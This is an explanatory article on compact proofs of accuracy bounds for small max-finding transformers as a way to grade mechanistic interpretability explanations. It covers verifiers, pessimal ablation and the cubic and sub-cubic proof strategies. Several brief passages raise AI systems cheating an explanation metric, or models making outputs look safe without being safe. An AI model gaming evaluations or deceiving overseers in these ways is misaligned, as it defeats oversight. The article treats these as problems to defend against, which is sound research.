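# Compact proofs as explanations of neural network behaviour

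## What are compact proofs meant to tell us about a neural network?

A compact proof is a mathematical proof about the behaviour of a particular trained neural network, short enough that checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every possible input. It usually establishes a lower bound on accuracy, meaning that the network gives the right answer on at least a stated share of all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Guarantees for Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved such bounds for 151 small networks trained to find the largest number in a short list. They used knowledge of how the networks work internally to shorten the proofs. They also proposed that a short proof of a strong result is evidence that somebody has understood the network.

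### The parts of a small transformer

The networks in that work are transformers, the design behind today's language models, and they are small enough to describe completely. Each input is a list of four tokens. Tokens in a language model are words or pieces of words, but here each one is a whole number from 0 to 63. Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, a little over eight thousand numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. A forward pass is one run of the network, in which the computer combines the tokens with the weights in a fixed order to produce an answer.

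The pass begins with the embedding, a table of weights in which each of the 64 tokens has a row. Each row is a vector, a list of 32 numbers. The computer looks up the row for each of the four tokens and adds another vector that depends on the token's place in the list. Researchers call the resulting vectors the residual stream, because later components add their outputs to these vectors rather than overwriting them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Its final state is the sum of the embedding and each component's output, so researchers can study the terms one at a time.

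Attention moves information between positions. The small network has a single attention head, and only the head's output at the last position affects the answer. Multiplying the last position's vector by one weight matrix gives a "query", and multiplying the vector at each position by another gives a "key". The score for a position is the dot product of the query and that position's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), divided by a constant. A function called softmax converts the four scores into positive shares that sum to one, with larger shares for higher scores. The head then averages information from the four positions, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the last position's vector.

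A final matrix converts that vector into 64 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit. Gross gives an example in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a seminar talk from February 2024. For the list 40, 62, 3, 0, the logit for 62 is 32.6, while the logits for 61 and 63 are 16.8 and 0.6. The network answers 62, which is correct.

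Large language models have many heads in each layer and many layers, and their vectors have thousands of entries. They also have a component that the small network lacks, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. An MLP works on one position at a time. In its simplest form it computes

W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of weights. The ReLU step replaces every negative number with zero. Because of that step the effect of two inputs together need not equal the sum of their separate effects, which makes an MLP much harder to reason about than a matrix multiplication.

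### Why a plausible account is not enough

Someone could read all eight thousand of the small transformer's weights and still not know how it finds the largest number. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers in a forward pass). Barez and colleagues contrast it with behavioural study, which records only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers often present their findings as a circuit, a subset of the network's components together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. One mechanistic explanation of the small transformer is that its attention head gives larger tokens more attention and copies the token with the most attention into the logits.

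Researchers usually test such an account by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input, and measuring how far performance falls. The larger the fall, the more the behaviour seems to depend on the component.

Accounts that look right often do badly when researchers test them this way. One well-known example is the account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated phrase. If "Durs" came before "ley" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the score of "ley" when "Durs" appears again. In the standard account, an earlier head labels each token with the token before it, and the induction head uses these labels to find the right place and copy the token there. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a test of this account on a language model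 with two layers. The experimenters kept the paths that are important in the account and replaced the activations on every other path into the induction heads with activations from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, the heads' contribution to the model's performance would have survived, but only 35% of it did. When the experimenters tested the account's three claims separately, 51%, 79% and 90% survived, so the omissions did more damage together than any of them did alone. Refined versions of the account reached 86% and 91%, but the 91% version scored higher partly because its claims were less specific.

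Ablation also does not establish what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, so the measured drop reflects the whole network's reaction as well as the head's role. They add that researchers can sometimes recover information from a network's activations that the network does not use. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a related difficulty when they extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. With circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits. A second method of finding circuits gave a gap of 5.4 points. Removing these circuits hurts performance, so they matter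 to the model, but they explain little about how it does a particular task.

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations in terms of logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in all. It is uncertain how far this result applies to large models, and a user who only wants to predict the network's behaviour may not mind having several explanations. The remedies that Méloux and colleagues discuss include a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also include a reason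 for leaving out the components it omits.

The field has not agreed on such a standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and notes that its practitioners share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. Proof is one candidate, but it is demanding. In Daniel Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross compares the task to explaining how a person grows, which would require both describing the growth processes and establishing that no molecule anywhere in the body acts as a poison. Interpretability researchers mostly describe the structure that produces a behaviour and spend little effort showing that nothing else in the network interferes. A proof has to do both. It must assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the worst values it could have,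 whereas an ordinary ablation would substitute zeros or typical values.

### A theorem about one set of weights

The theorem itself is simple to state. Write M for the network with its weights fixed, and M(t) for its answer to the list t. The claim is that

M(t) = max(t) for at least a share b of the 64⁴ possible lists t.

The number b is the accuracy bound. If the proof is correct, no overlooked list can bring the network's accuracy below b. The bound may still be useless. A bound of "at least 0%", for example, is true of every network, and researchers call such uninformative bounds vacuous.

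A proof's advantage over testing on a sample is that a sample can miss rare failures entirely. The network in Gross's talk is right on 99.73% of all lists, which leaves about 45,000 lists on which it is wrong. A tester who tried 100 lists at random would see no error about three times in four. A larger sample would estimate the average accuracy well with little effort, so a proof has no great advantage if only the average matters.

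An accuracy bound does not rule out rare failures. A bound of 98% allows about 335,000 wrong answers and does not show which inputs produce them. When Filan raised this problem, Gross replied that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. One can therefore use the same method to give dangerous cases more weight or to seek a guarantee that covers every input. Gross conceded that the bounds might then be much worse.

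Results in the PAC-Bayes tradition give statistical guarantees about the networks that a partly random training procedure will produce. Gross and colleagues instead prove a separate bound for each of their 151 networks, using its weights as they are after training. Their theorems also cover the whole range of inputs, whereas most formal verification of neural networks has dealt with local questions, such as whether a small change to one input can change the output.

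For a network this small there is an obvious way to prove the theorem, which is to run every list and count the correct answers. This is the brute-force proof. With four tokens there are

64⁴ = 16,777,216

lists, and Gross told Filan that checking them takes a minute or a minute and a half. Every further token multiplies the number of lists by 64. With twenty tokens there are

64²⁰ = 2¹²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁶

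lists, and at the same speed the check would take more than 10²³ years, around ten trillion times the age of the universe. A larger vocabulary has a similar effect. Language models commonly have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more, and with 50,000 there are already about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, shorter than most sentences.

A proof for longer inputs must therefore cover many of them at once. This is valid only if the network handles those inputs in the same or nearly the same way, and the person writing the proof can say how the handling is similar. A mechanistic explanation identifies that similarity. For example, if the answer depends almost entirely on the one token that gets most of the attention, the proof can treat lists that differ only in their other tokens as a single case, with an allowance for the small influence of those other tokens.

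### From guarantees to grades

Gross came to the subject from software verification, which proves programs correct. As a doctoral student, Gross worked on verifying code for the encryption behind HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Gross is also on the development team of Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, funded the project on neural networks. Its founder, Paul Christiano, gave the initial support and advice.

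Filan asked whether the purpose was to obtain proofs about networks or to measure how good an explanation is. Gross answered that the work had started as a search for proofs and then "sort of morphed" into a way of measuring explanations, because proofs about networks are so hard to get. The change was mostly in emphasis. The February 2024 talk had "Guarantees-Driven" in its title, but its subtitle already presented proof size as a metric for how detailed an understanding is. *Compact Proofs* (Gibson, Gross and colleagues, 2024), a talk given that October, emphasized measurement in its subtitle, "Measuring Quality of Understanding with a Compression-Based Metric", but still listed guarantees among the reasons for the work.

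To be useful as guarantees, compact proofs must establish high enough bounds for the networks people rely on and the inputs they worry about. A guarantee is of little practical help if it covers only a toy network, or if it establishes only 30% accuracy for a network that is nearly always right.

Grading explanations requires a measure on which bad explanations cannot score well. Existing tests mostly measure faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what happens inside the network. Gross objects that "I ran the model" passes every such test. A full record of the computation on all inputs is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Counting the proof's length, measured as the computation needed to check it, penalises such a record. An explanation scores well if it allows a short proof while keeping the bound close to the network's true accuracy.

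Gross wants such a score mainly because of automation. AI systems can already produce explanations of other networks in bulk. Gross mentions an OpenAI project in which one language model labelled the neurons of another, but it was hard to tell how far to trust the labels. A developer who trains or instructs a system to produce explanations needs a target that the system cannot hit by cheating, and a valid proof, with its length and bound, is a candidate.

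A proof can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly. Checking every four-token input by brute force gives the best possible guarantee but no insight. A short proof with a weak bound guarantees little, but the step where the bound weakens sharply can show researchers which part of the network they do not yet understand.

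## How does an explanation become a proof, and how is the proof scored?

A compact proof puts a floor under a network's average score. Gross and colleagues write the theorem in a general form:

s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

Here t is an input, l is its correct label and M(t) is the network's output. The scoring function f turns the label and the output into a number. D is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, so it determines how much each input counts. E is the average over D, so s̄ is the network's true average score, and b is the proved lower bound on that average.

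The accuracy bound for lists of numbers is the special case where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives every list the same weight. Changing f or D gives other theorems. For example, f could be log-loss, which measures how much probability the network gives to the right answer.

### A program and an argument about it

The proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that this number is never too high:

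C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ] for every choice of weights M′.

A researcher runs C on the network of interest and gets b. Together, Q and a record of that run prove the theorem.

Gibson and colleagues' program for the brute-force proof is only a few lines of Python. Q is trivial here because the program's result is the accuracy by definition. Shorter proofs need a more substantial Q because their programs skip most of the lists, and the researcher has to show that skipping them can never make the result too high.

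Gross told Filan that the team writes C in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and Q with pen and paper. Both could go into a proof assistant such as Coq. The proof is still incomplete because Q is about exact real numbers, while a computer rounds. Gross and colleagues write that a complete proof would also bound the rounding errors in C and in the network and subtract them from b. They leave that step to future work and expect existing methods to handle it.

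Q holds for any weights, so researchers can prove it once and reuse it for every network of the same design. The record of running C is specific to one network and contains every arithmetic step. It is also the longer part of the proof, since even a list of the weights is much longer than any reasonable Q. Gross and colleagues therefore use the length of this record as the length of the proof.

### Measuring length and tightness

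They measure a proof's length in two ways. The first is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications the computer carries out. The second is how fast that number grows as the network and its inputs get larger. If a proof's length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, doubling the vocabulary makes the proof eight times as long. For lists of four tokens, the same change makes a brute-force proof about 32 times as long, because there are 16 times as many lists and each forward pass takes about twice as many operations.

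These measures count the time needed to check a proof but not the time needed to find it, including any months somebody spent studying the network. For example, a singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. Someone has to compute the pieces, but a checker only needs to confirm that they have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix. Gross and colleagues count only the time for that check. This makes sense if length is meant to describe the explanation, since an explanation is no worse for having been hard to discover. However, a short proof may have taken a great deal of work to produce. Anything the checker must read still adds to the length, so a researcher cannot shorten a proof by supplying a long table of answers.

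Tightness is the ratio b/s̄, the proved bound divided by the true accuracy. If a network is right on 95% of inputs and the proof establishes a bound of 76%, the tightness is 0.8. Dividing by the true accuracy keeps the network's own mistakes from counting against the explanation. For longer lists, where brute force is infeasible, Gross and colleagues estimate the true accuracy from a sample, so the ratio is also an estimate, though the bound b is still proved.

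### The straight line and the curve above it

Each proof is a point on a graph with proof length on the horizontal axis and the accuracy bound on the vertical axis. The empty proof is at the bottom left, because it takes no computation and establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%. The brute-force proof is far to the right, at the height of the true accuracy.

Between them lie proofs that check only some of the inputs and count the rest as wrong. If there are N equally likely inputs and the checker runs the network on n that it gets right, the proved accuracy is n/N. The bound therefore rises linearly with n until it reaches the true accuracy, then stays flat. As Gross pointed out to Filan, the prover may choose inputs that the network gets right, because choosing them is part of finding the proof. Reaching this line requires no understanding of the network.

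An explanation is useful if it leads to proofs above the line. The best of these proofs form a Pareto frontier, a curve showing the highest bound proved so far at each proof length. A better explanation pushes the curve outward. Gross describes the goal as minimising length for a fixed bound or maximising the bound for a fixed length. Shorter proofs still tend to have weaker bounds, because a simplified account of a network is rarely exact and the proof must allow for the difference.

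The curve does not always rank explanations, because one may do better with short proofs and another with long ones, and there is no agreed way to trade length against tightness. Filan suggested using the area between the straight line and the curve as a score. Gross replied that much of the space above the curve may be impossible to reach. For instance, with a budget of one forward pass, a prover can do little better than check a single input. It would be fairer to compare each proof with the best possible proof of the same length, but finding the best ones would mean searching through all possible proofs.

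Gross offered a more practical target for proof length. Brute force takes roughly as many operations as the number of weights multiplied by the number of inputs, and a very good explanation might reduce this to the sum of the two numbers. With a million weights and a million inputs, that would be about two million operations instead of about a trillion, enough to go through the weights once and the data once. A proof can be shorter still if the inputs follow a simple rule, such as "all lists of four numbers", because the checker then doesn't need to read each input.

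### Shortening the computation, not the network

A compact proof shortens the record of running the network on all the inputs, not the description of the network. Gross gave Filan the example of a network that always finds the largest number. "It computes the maximum" is a very short description of the network's behaviour, but it leaves out how its weights produce that behaviour. A proof has to start from the weights and show that they produce it.

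The two kinds of compression don't always go together. A loop in a computer program may take one line to write and a billion steps to run. The reverse happens with DeepSeek-V3, a language model that uses only about 40 billion of its 600 to 700 billion weights for any one token, by Gross's rough figures. Describing the model means listing all of its weights, but the record of running it is about as long as for a 40-billion-weight model. A researcher who wants to shorten that record may even replace a network with a larger one, if the larger one does less work on each input.

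### From an idealised model to a bound

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to turn an explanation into a bound. The method uses a verifier, a version of the program C that takes both the weights and the explanation as input. The verifier works in four steps.

1. Build an idealised model, which is the network as it would be if the explanation were exactly true.
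2. For each input, find a lower bound on the idealised model's margin, meaning the gap between its logit for the right answer and its highest logit for a wrong one.
3. For each input, find an upper bound on the distance between the idealised model's logits and the real network's.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than the distance. Their share of all inputs is the accuracy bound.

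To see why this works, write L(z) for the real network's logit for answer z, L̃(z) for the idealised model's, and y for the right answer. The margin m and the distance d are

m = L̃(y) − max L̃(z),

d = L̃(y) − L(y) + max |L̃(z) − L(z)|,

where each maximum runs over the wrong answers z. The first part of d measures how far the real network falls short on the right answer. The second is the largest error on any wrong answer. It follows that

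L(y) − L(z) ≥ m − d for every wrong answer z.

If m is greater than d, the right answer must have the highest logit in the real network too.

Computing the margin and the distance separately for every input would take the verifier as long as brute force. Step 2 saves time by using the structure of the idealised model. If the explanation implies that this model treats all inputs alike, a single computation gives the margin for all of them. In step 3, the verifier can compare the weights of the two models and work out how much the differences could matter, without running both on every input. Gross told Filan that nearly all of the computation goes into bounding the distance, and extremely little into the idealised model.

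Suppose a network chooses among three answers and there are four equally likely inputs. According to the explanation, the network always gives the right answer a logit of 5 and each wrong answer a logit of 2, so the idealised model's margin is 3 on every input.

| Input | Real logit, right answer | Real logits, wrong answers | Exact distance | Cheap upper bound on distance | Network right? | Proved? |
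|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.3, 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.6, 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.5, 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | yes | no |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.1, 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | no | no |

The verifier uses only the margin and the easily computed upper bound on the distance. It certifies inputs 1 and 2, which proves an accuracy of at least 50%, although the true accuracy is 75%. The network is right on input 3, but the upper bound of 3.4 is larger than the margin, so the verifier must count the input as a possible mistake. The exact distance of 2.6 is small enough to certify the input and would raise the proven accuracy to 75%, but computing it requires running the network on that input.

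### What happens if the explanation is false

Wu and colleagues require the verifier to produce a valid bound whatever explanation it receives. Otherwise, they note, someone could supply a false accuracy figure as the "explanation" and have the verifier return it. The verifier may use an explanation to decide what to compute, but it must check everything the bound depends on against the weights.

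Suppose someone tries to make input 4 in the example pass by proposing an idealised model that exaggerates, giving the right answer a logit of 9 and the wrong answers 0. The margin rises from 3 to 9, but the exact distance from the real network rises from 3.6 to 9.6, so the input still fails. No idealised model can make it pass, because the real network gets it wrong. A bad explanation can make the bound too low but never too high, so people can safely accept explanations from an automated system they do not trust.

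Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they do not regard a vacuous bound as strong evidence against it. A bound may be low because whoever translated the informal explanation into a verifier made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, or because the explanation is correct but incomplete.

### Assuming the worst, case by case

Gibson and colleagues describe a proof as a "sound computation of worst-case error". Gross and colleagues use the term "pessimal ablation" for assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

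Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a logit at least 1.5 higher than any other answer's, and the unexplained part can add anything from −1 to 1 to each logit. If researchers set the unexplained part to zero, the lead stays at 1.5 and the explanation passes the test. A pessimal ablation uses the worst values in that range, so the right answer's logit falls by 1 and the other answer's rises by 1. The lead becomes −0.5, and the proof has to count the input as wrong. If researchers could prove that the unexplained part changes each logit by at most 0.5, the lead would be at least 0.5, and the proof could count the input as correct.

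Carrying out a separate pessimal ablation for every input would again take too much computation, so Gross and colleagues look for the worst result in each group of inputs. To reduce the computation this requires, they allow "relaxed" inputs, which need not match any real input. For example, a relaxed list might combine the most harmful token with the most harmful position, even if no list in the group contains both. Q proves that every real input scores at least as well as some relaxed input, and that the worst relaxed inputs belong to a small set of extreme cases, so the program only has to evaluate that set.

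Gross told Filan that he first sets a limit on the proof's length, such as the cube of the vocabulary size. The limit determines how many cases the proof can distinguish. He then goes through the network part by part, looking for the division into cases that captures the most variation within that limit. Grouping inputs more coarsely shortens the proof, but one bad input can then spoil the result for many good ones in its group.

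If case i has probability pᵢ and the worst score in it is at least bᵢ, the overall bound is

b = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₙbₙ.

To give dangerous cases more weight, as Gross suggested, a researcher raises their pᵢ. Suppose three cases make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the inputs, and the proof succeeds for the two common cases but fails for the rare one. The overall bound is 99%. If the rare case is the dangerous one, the researcher can give it half of the total weight without changing the rest of the proof, and the bound drops to 50%. Proving that the network never fails requires a perfect score in every case, but a researcher can prove an upper limit on the number of inputs where it fails by adding up the sizes of the cases where the proof does not succeed.

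Each bᵢ holds for the worst input in its case, so the bound does not depend on how likely the inputs within a case are. A researcher can therefore obtain a bound for any distribution over the same inputs, including one an adversary chooses. The bound may be poor, however, because a proof designed for one distribution may use too little computation on the inputs that matter under another, as Gross and colleagues note.

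### Behaviour that nobody can specify

The template applies to any behaviour for which we can write down f. This is easy when the task is to find the largest number in a list, since one line of code gives the right answer. Nobody has a comparable definition of a helpful reply or a safe plan. Filan said to Gross that it isn't obvious what to prove about a large model. Gross called this "much less of an issue" than the difficulty of proving anything about such a model.

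Gross suggests starting with a weak stand-in for safety. For example, f could be a second language model's verdict on whether each output is safe. That verdict is not an acceptable definition of safety, but a compact enough proof could teach people why the outputs pass the test. They might find that the outputs are safe, or that the model only makes them look safe. Gross hopes that the parts of the network that matter for the stand-in will also matter for safety itself.

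Filan objected that the hard problems in AI safety are outputs that look good without being good, and catastrophic behaviour on rare future inputs. For rare inputs, Gross proposed a very broad input distribution D, such as all sequences of tokens up to a certain length, weighted equally. But almost all such sequences are gibberish, so a bound of 99.9% could hold even if the model failed on every sentence a person might type. Either the bound would have to be perfect or somebody would have to choose the weights carefully. The second model also makes the proof harder, because the theorem must cover the behaviour of two networks together.

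A narrow specification can still be valuable if the proof covers every input. Gross gave the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". A proof of this without exceptions would also prove that no attacker can run arbitrary code in the browser, since such an attacker could make it print. A proof that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out such an attack.

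## How does this work on a transformer that finds the largest number?

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper about producing compact proofs for larger models, credits Gross and colleagues with the first use of such proofs in mechanistic interpretability. They picked the simplest task they could because verifying any large program takes a lot of computation, and they first wanted to know whether anyone could reason about a trained network's behaviour with less computation than brute force. They used lists of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could run the brute-force proof, which gave them the exact accuracy to compare with every other bound. The final version of their paper appeared at the NeurIPS 2024 conference under a new title, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

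Each network has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The team trained 151 of them, each with a different random seed and therefore different starting weights. Training used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of all possible lists, and took less than an hour on one processor. The trained networks average 99.92% accuracy over all lists. The researchers studied one network closely, then used summary statistics to check that the others work the same way. They also wrote 102 proof strategies, each with its own version of the program C, and ran them all on every network.

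### Three paths through the network

Without an MLP, softmax is the only step in the network that is more complicated than adding and multiplying matrices. Researchers can therefore multiply the weight matrices together in advance and read off what the network does with each token. This gives three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The query-key circuit determines where the head attends. Its entry A(q, t) is the attention score of token t when the last token in the list is q.
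- The output-value circuit determines what the head does with a token it attends to. Its entry V(t, z) is the amount the head would add to the logit for answer z if all the attention went to token t.
- The direct path bypasses the head. Its entry D(q, z) is the amount that the last token q adds to the logit for z on its own.

For a list t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ whose last token is q = t₄, the logit for z is

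L(z) = α₁V(t₁, z) + α₂V(t₂, z) + α₃V(t₃, z) + α₄V(t₄, z) + D(q, z),

where α₁ to α₄ are the attention shares that softmax produces from the four scores. The places of the tokens in the list also have a small effect. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of position into the token tables and keep only the remainder in two small tables of its own.

### How the network finds the largest number

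A singular value decomposition of the query-key table provides the evidence that the head gives larger tokens more attention. The decomposition splits the table into a sum of pieces, each of which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers, with a singular value that gives its size. Across the 151 networks, the largest piece has a singular value of about 7,800 and the next has one of about 13, so the largest piece alone describes nearly the whole table.

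That piece is also easy to interpret. The numbers in its column, which belong to the last token, are almost all equal. The numbers in its row, which belong to the token receiving attention, rise steadily from 0 to 63. The attention score therefore depends on the size of the token receiving attention and hardly at all on the last token. After the division by a constant that precedes softmax, the score rises by an average of 1.24 each time the token goes up by one. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios, so each number gets about

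e^1.24 ≈ 3.4

times as much attention as the number just below it. In the list 40, 36, 20, 5 the head would give 40 more than 99% of its attention. In the list 40, 39, 20, 5 the share falls to about 77%, and in the list 40, 39, 39, 39 it is only 53%. The hard lists are the ones where other numbers come close to the largest.

The output-value table gives evidence that the head copies. If it does, the largest entry in the row for token t should be the one for answer t. This is true for every token above about 6, and the other entries are on average 22 lower. The exceptions rarely matter, because the largest number in a random list is that small only about 0.01% of the time.

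The remaining parts of the network have little effect. When the researchers set the influence of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Entries in the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size, which is small compared with the differences in the output-value table.

### The cubic proof: three numbers stand for all

Gross and colleagues' first shortcut reduces the number of lists to check from 64⁴ to something on the order of 64³. It uses only two parts of the explanation above, the separation into three paths and the fact that position matters little. It does not use the fact that larger tokens get more attention.

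The head's output is a weighted average of what it would copy from each token. Bounding that average by its most extreme member is too pessimistic, because it assumes that all the attention goes to the most harmful token. The largest number then gets no attention, so the network has no way to find it and the bound is 0%. A useful bound requires a worst case in which the largest number still gets a realistic share of the attention.

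They find one by comparing lists. Call the right answer y and choose some wrong answer z. Each token t has a weight w(t), which is e raised to its attention score. It also has a value v(t) = V(t, z) − V(t, y), which measures how strongly it favours the wrong answer over the right one. The head's overall push towards the wrong answer is

S = [w(t₁)v(t₁) + … + w(t₄)v(t₄)] / [w(t₁) + … + w(t₄)].

The network prefers y to z if S plus the contribution of the direct path is below zero.

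Suppose a list contains two different small tokens, a and b. Compare it with the list that has a in both places and the list that has b in both places, leaving the other tokens alone. If position has no effect, the top of the fraction for the mixed list is exactly halfway between the tops for the other two lists, and the same is true of the bottom. It follows that

S(a, b) = [top(a, a) + top(b, b)] / [bottom(a, a) + bottom(b, b)].

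This is a weighted average of S(a, a) and S(b, b), so it lies between them, and the mixed list is no worse than the worse of the two purer lists.

As an example with invented values, take the list 50, 49, 48, 50. Let each 50 have weight 1 and value −20, the 49 have weight 0.3 and value 30, and the 48 have weight 0.1 and value 40. Then S is −11.3. Replacing the 48 with a second 49 gives −8.5, and replacing the 49 with a second 48 gives −14.5. If the network answers correctly on both of those lists, it must answer correctly on the original.

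The same reasoning works for three different small tokens. The program only needs to check "pure" lists, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the largest number, the last token, and one other smaller token that may appear several times. The order of the tokens still slightly affects attention, so the program checks two extreme orders: one with the small tokens in the places that attract the most attention, and one with them in the places that attract the least. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order is always one of these two.

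The program then has to turn results about pure lists into a count of all lists. It fixes the largest number, the last token, and how many of the first three places hold smaller numbers. It tries each possible smaller number and records which ones pass. Any combination of passing numbers must also pass. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last token is also 50, and two of the first three places hold smaller numbers. There are 50 candidates, from 0 to 49. If 48 of them pass, the program can certify

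3 × 48² = 6,912

of the 7,500 lists of this kind after only 50 checks. (The factor of 3 is the number of ways to choose the two places.) Over all combinations there are about 179,000 checks to make, compared with almost 17 million lists.

The cubic proof establishes an average accuracy of 95.3%, with a standard deviation across networks of less than one percentage point. The team estimates that it takes about 2²⁵ operations, while brute force takes 2⁴⁷. Checking lists one at a time for 2²⁵ operations would prove an accuracy far below 1%, so the cubic proof lies well above the straight line for proofs that require no understanding of the network.

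The gap of about 4.6 points between the bound and the true accuracy comes from several pessimistic steps. For example, the program picks the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token's contribution, but in the real network all of these would have to favour the same wrong answer to cause a mistake. When the program calculates how positions affect the logits, it also assumes that the most harmful position gets all the attention.

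The computation saved over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most of them on longer lists with the same vocabulary, and reused the same proof strategies. The cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

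### Treating small numbers as a group

Cubic growth is still steep. A vocabulary of 64 gives about 260,000 combinations of three tokens, but a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 would give more than 10¹⁴. The other 100 strategies are all "sub-cubic", meaning that the program never goes through every such combination. To get a useful bound under that restriction, the researchers have to use the rest of the explanation.

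The cubic program tries every possible third token, although the head gives almost no attention to numbers far below the largest. Gross and colleagues therefore start by choosing a gap g for each case and treating all numbers at least g below the largest as a single group. The program then evaluates one fictitious number that combines the highest attention score in the group with the most harmful effect in the group. If the network would answer correctly even then, this one check proves that it answers correctly on every list whose smaller numbers belong to the group.

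Measurements on the network studied closely in the paper show why this can work. If the head gave all its attention to the largest number, the right answer would usually lead by at least 7. If a smaller number had all the attention, it could typically push a wrong answer forward by about 43. But a number one below the largest gets only about a third as much attention, which reduces its push to about 13. The push falls to about 1.1 for a number three below the largest and about 0.3 for a number four below. Beyond that, it makes little difference which small number is in the list.

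Most of the gaps lie between 1 and 5. The program counts a list as wrong if it contains a number closer to the largest than the gap allows, unless the two are equal. This rule excludes about 6.9% of lists. Gross and colleagues sketch a way to recover some of them but did not implement it. Finding the best gaps is slow, and a simple search takes longer than brute force. However, only reading and checking the table of gaps counts towards the proof's length.

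### Keeping related quantities together

Grouping leaves another cubic calculation. For every pair of largest number and last token, the program should add the contributions of the head and the direct path for each of the 64 possible answers, which again takes 64³ sums. Finding the worst contribution of each part separately and adding the two takes less computation, but the worst cases may belong to different answers.

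The "mean+diff trick" reduces this loss. Suppose f(x, y) is the lead that the head gives the right answer over wrong answer y when the largest number is x. Suppose g(y, z) is the lead that the direct path adds when the last token is z. The program needs a lower limit on f + g without going through every combination of x, y and z. Write ḡ(y) for the average of g over all last tokens. Then

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

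Each minimum on the right involves only two of the three variables. The first combines the head's effect with the direct path's typical effect on the same answer. The second contains only the direct path's deviation from that typical effect.

Here is an invented example with one largest number, three wrong answers and two possible last tokens, A and B. Each entry is the right answer's lead over a wrong answer.

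| Wrong answer | Head | Direct path, last token A | Direct path, last token B | Direct path, average | Head plus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 13 |

The actual smallest total lead is 11, which occurs for wrong answer 1 with last token A (10 + 1) and for wrong answer 2 with either last token (1 + 10). Adding the smallest lead from the head to the smallest lead from the direct path gives a lower limit of only 1 + 1 = 2, because the head is weakest on answer 2 and the direct path is weakest on answer 1. With mean+diff, the smallest entry in the last column is 11. The direct path never falls more than 1 below its average, so the lower limit is 11 − 1 = 10.

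The inequality is true for any numbers, but it gives a good result only if g depends much more on y than on z, so choosing where to use it requires some knowledge of the network. In these networks, the direct path mostly adds a general preference for larger answers, whatever the last token is, so an average over last tokens captures much of its effect. The researchers treat the attention shares similarly. Across the 151 networks, the basic sub-cubic proof establishes an average of 70.2% with mean+diff and 34.9% without it, for about the same number of operations.

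### Avoiding the multiplication of large matrices

Even the basic sub-cubic proof has to compute the three tables in full. The query-key table, for example, is the product of four smaller matrices, and multiplying them takes a number of operations proportional to v²d, where v is the size of the vocabulary and d is the width of the vectors. But one piece accounts for nearly all of this table, so the program can compute that piece in fewer operations, use it in place of the table, and bound the error. This is called a low-rank approximation, because the rank of a matrix is the number of such pieces needed to build it.

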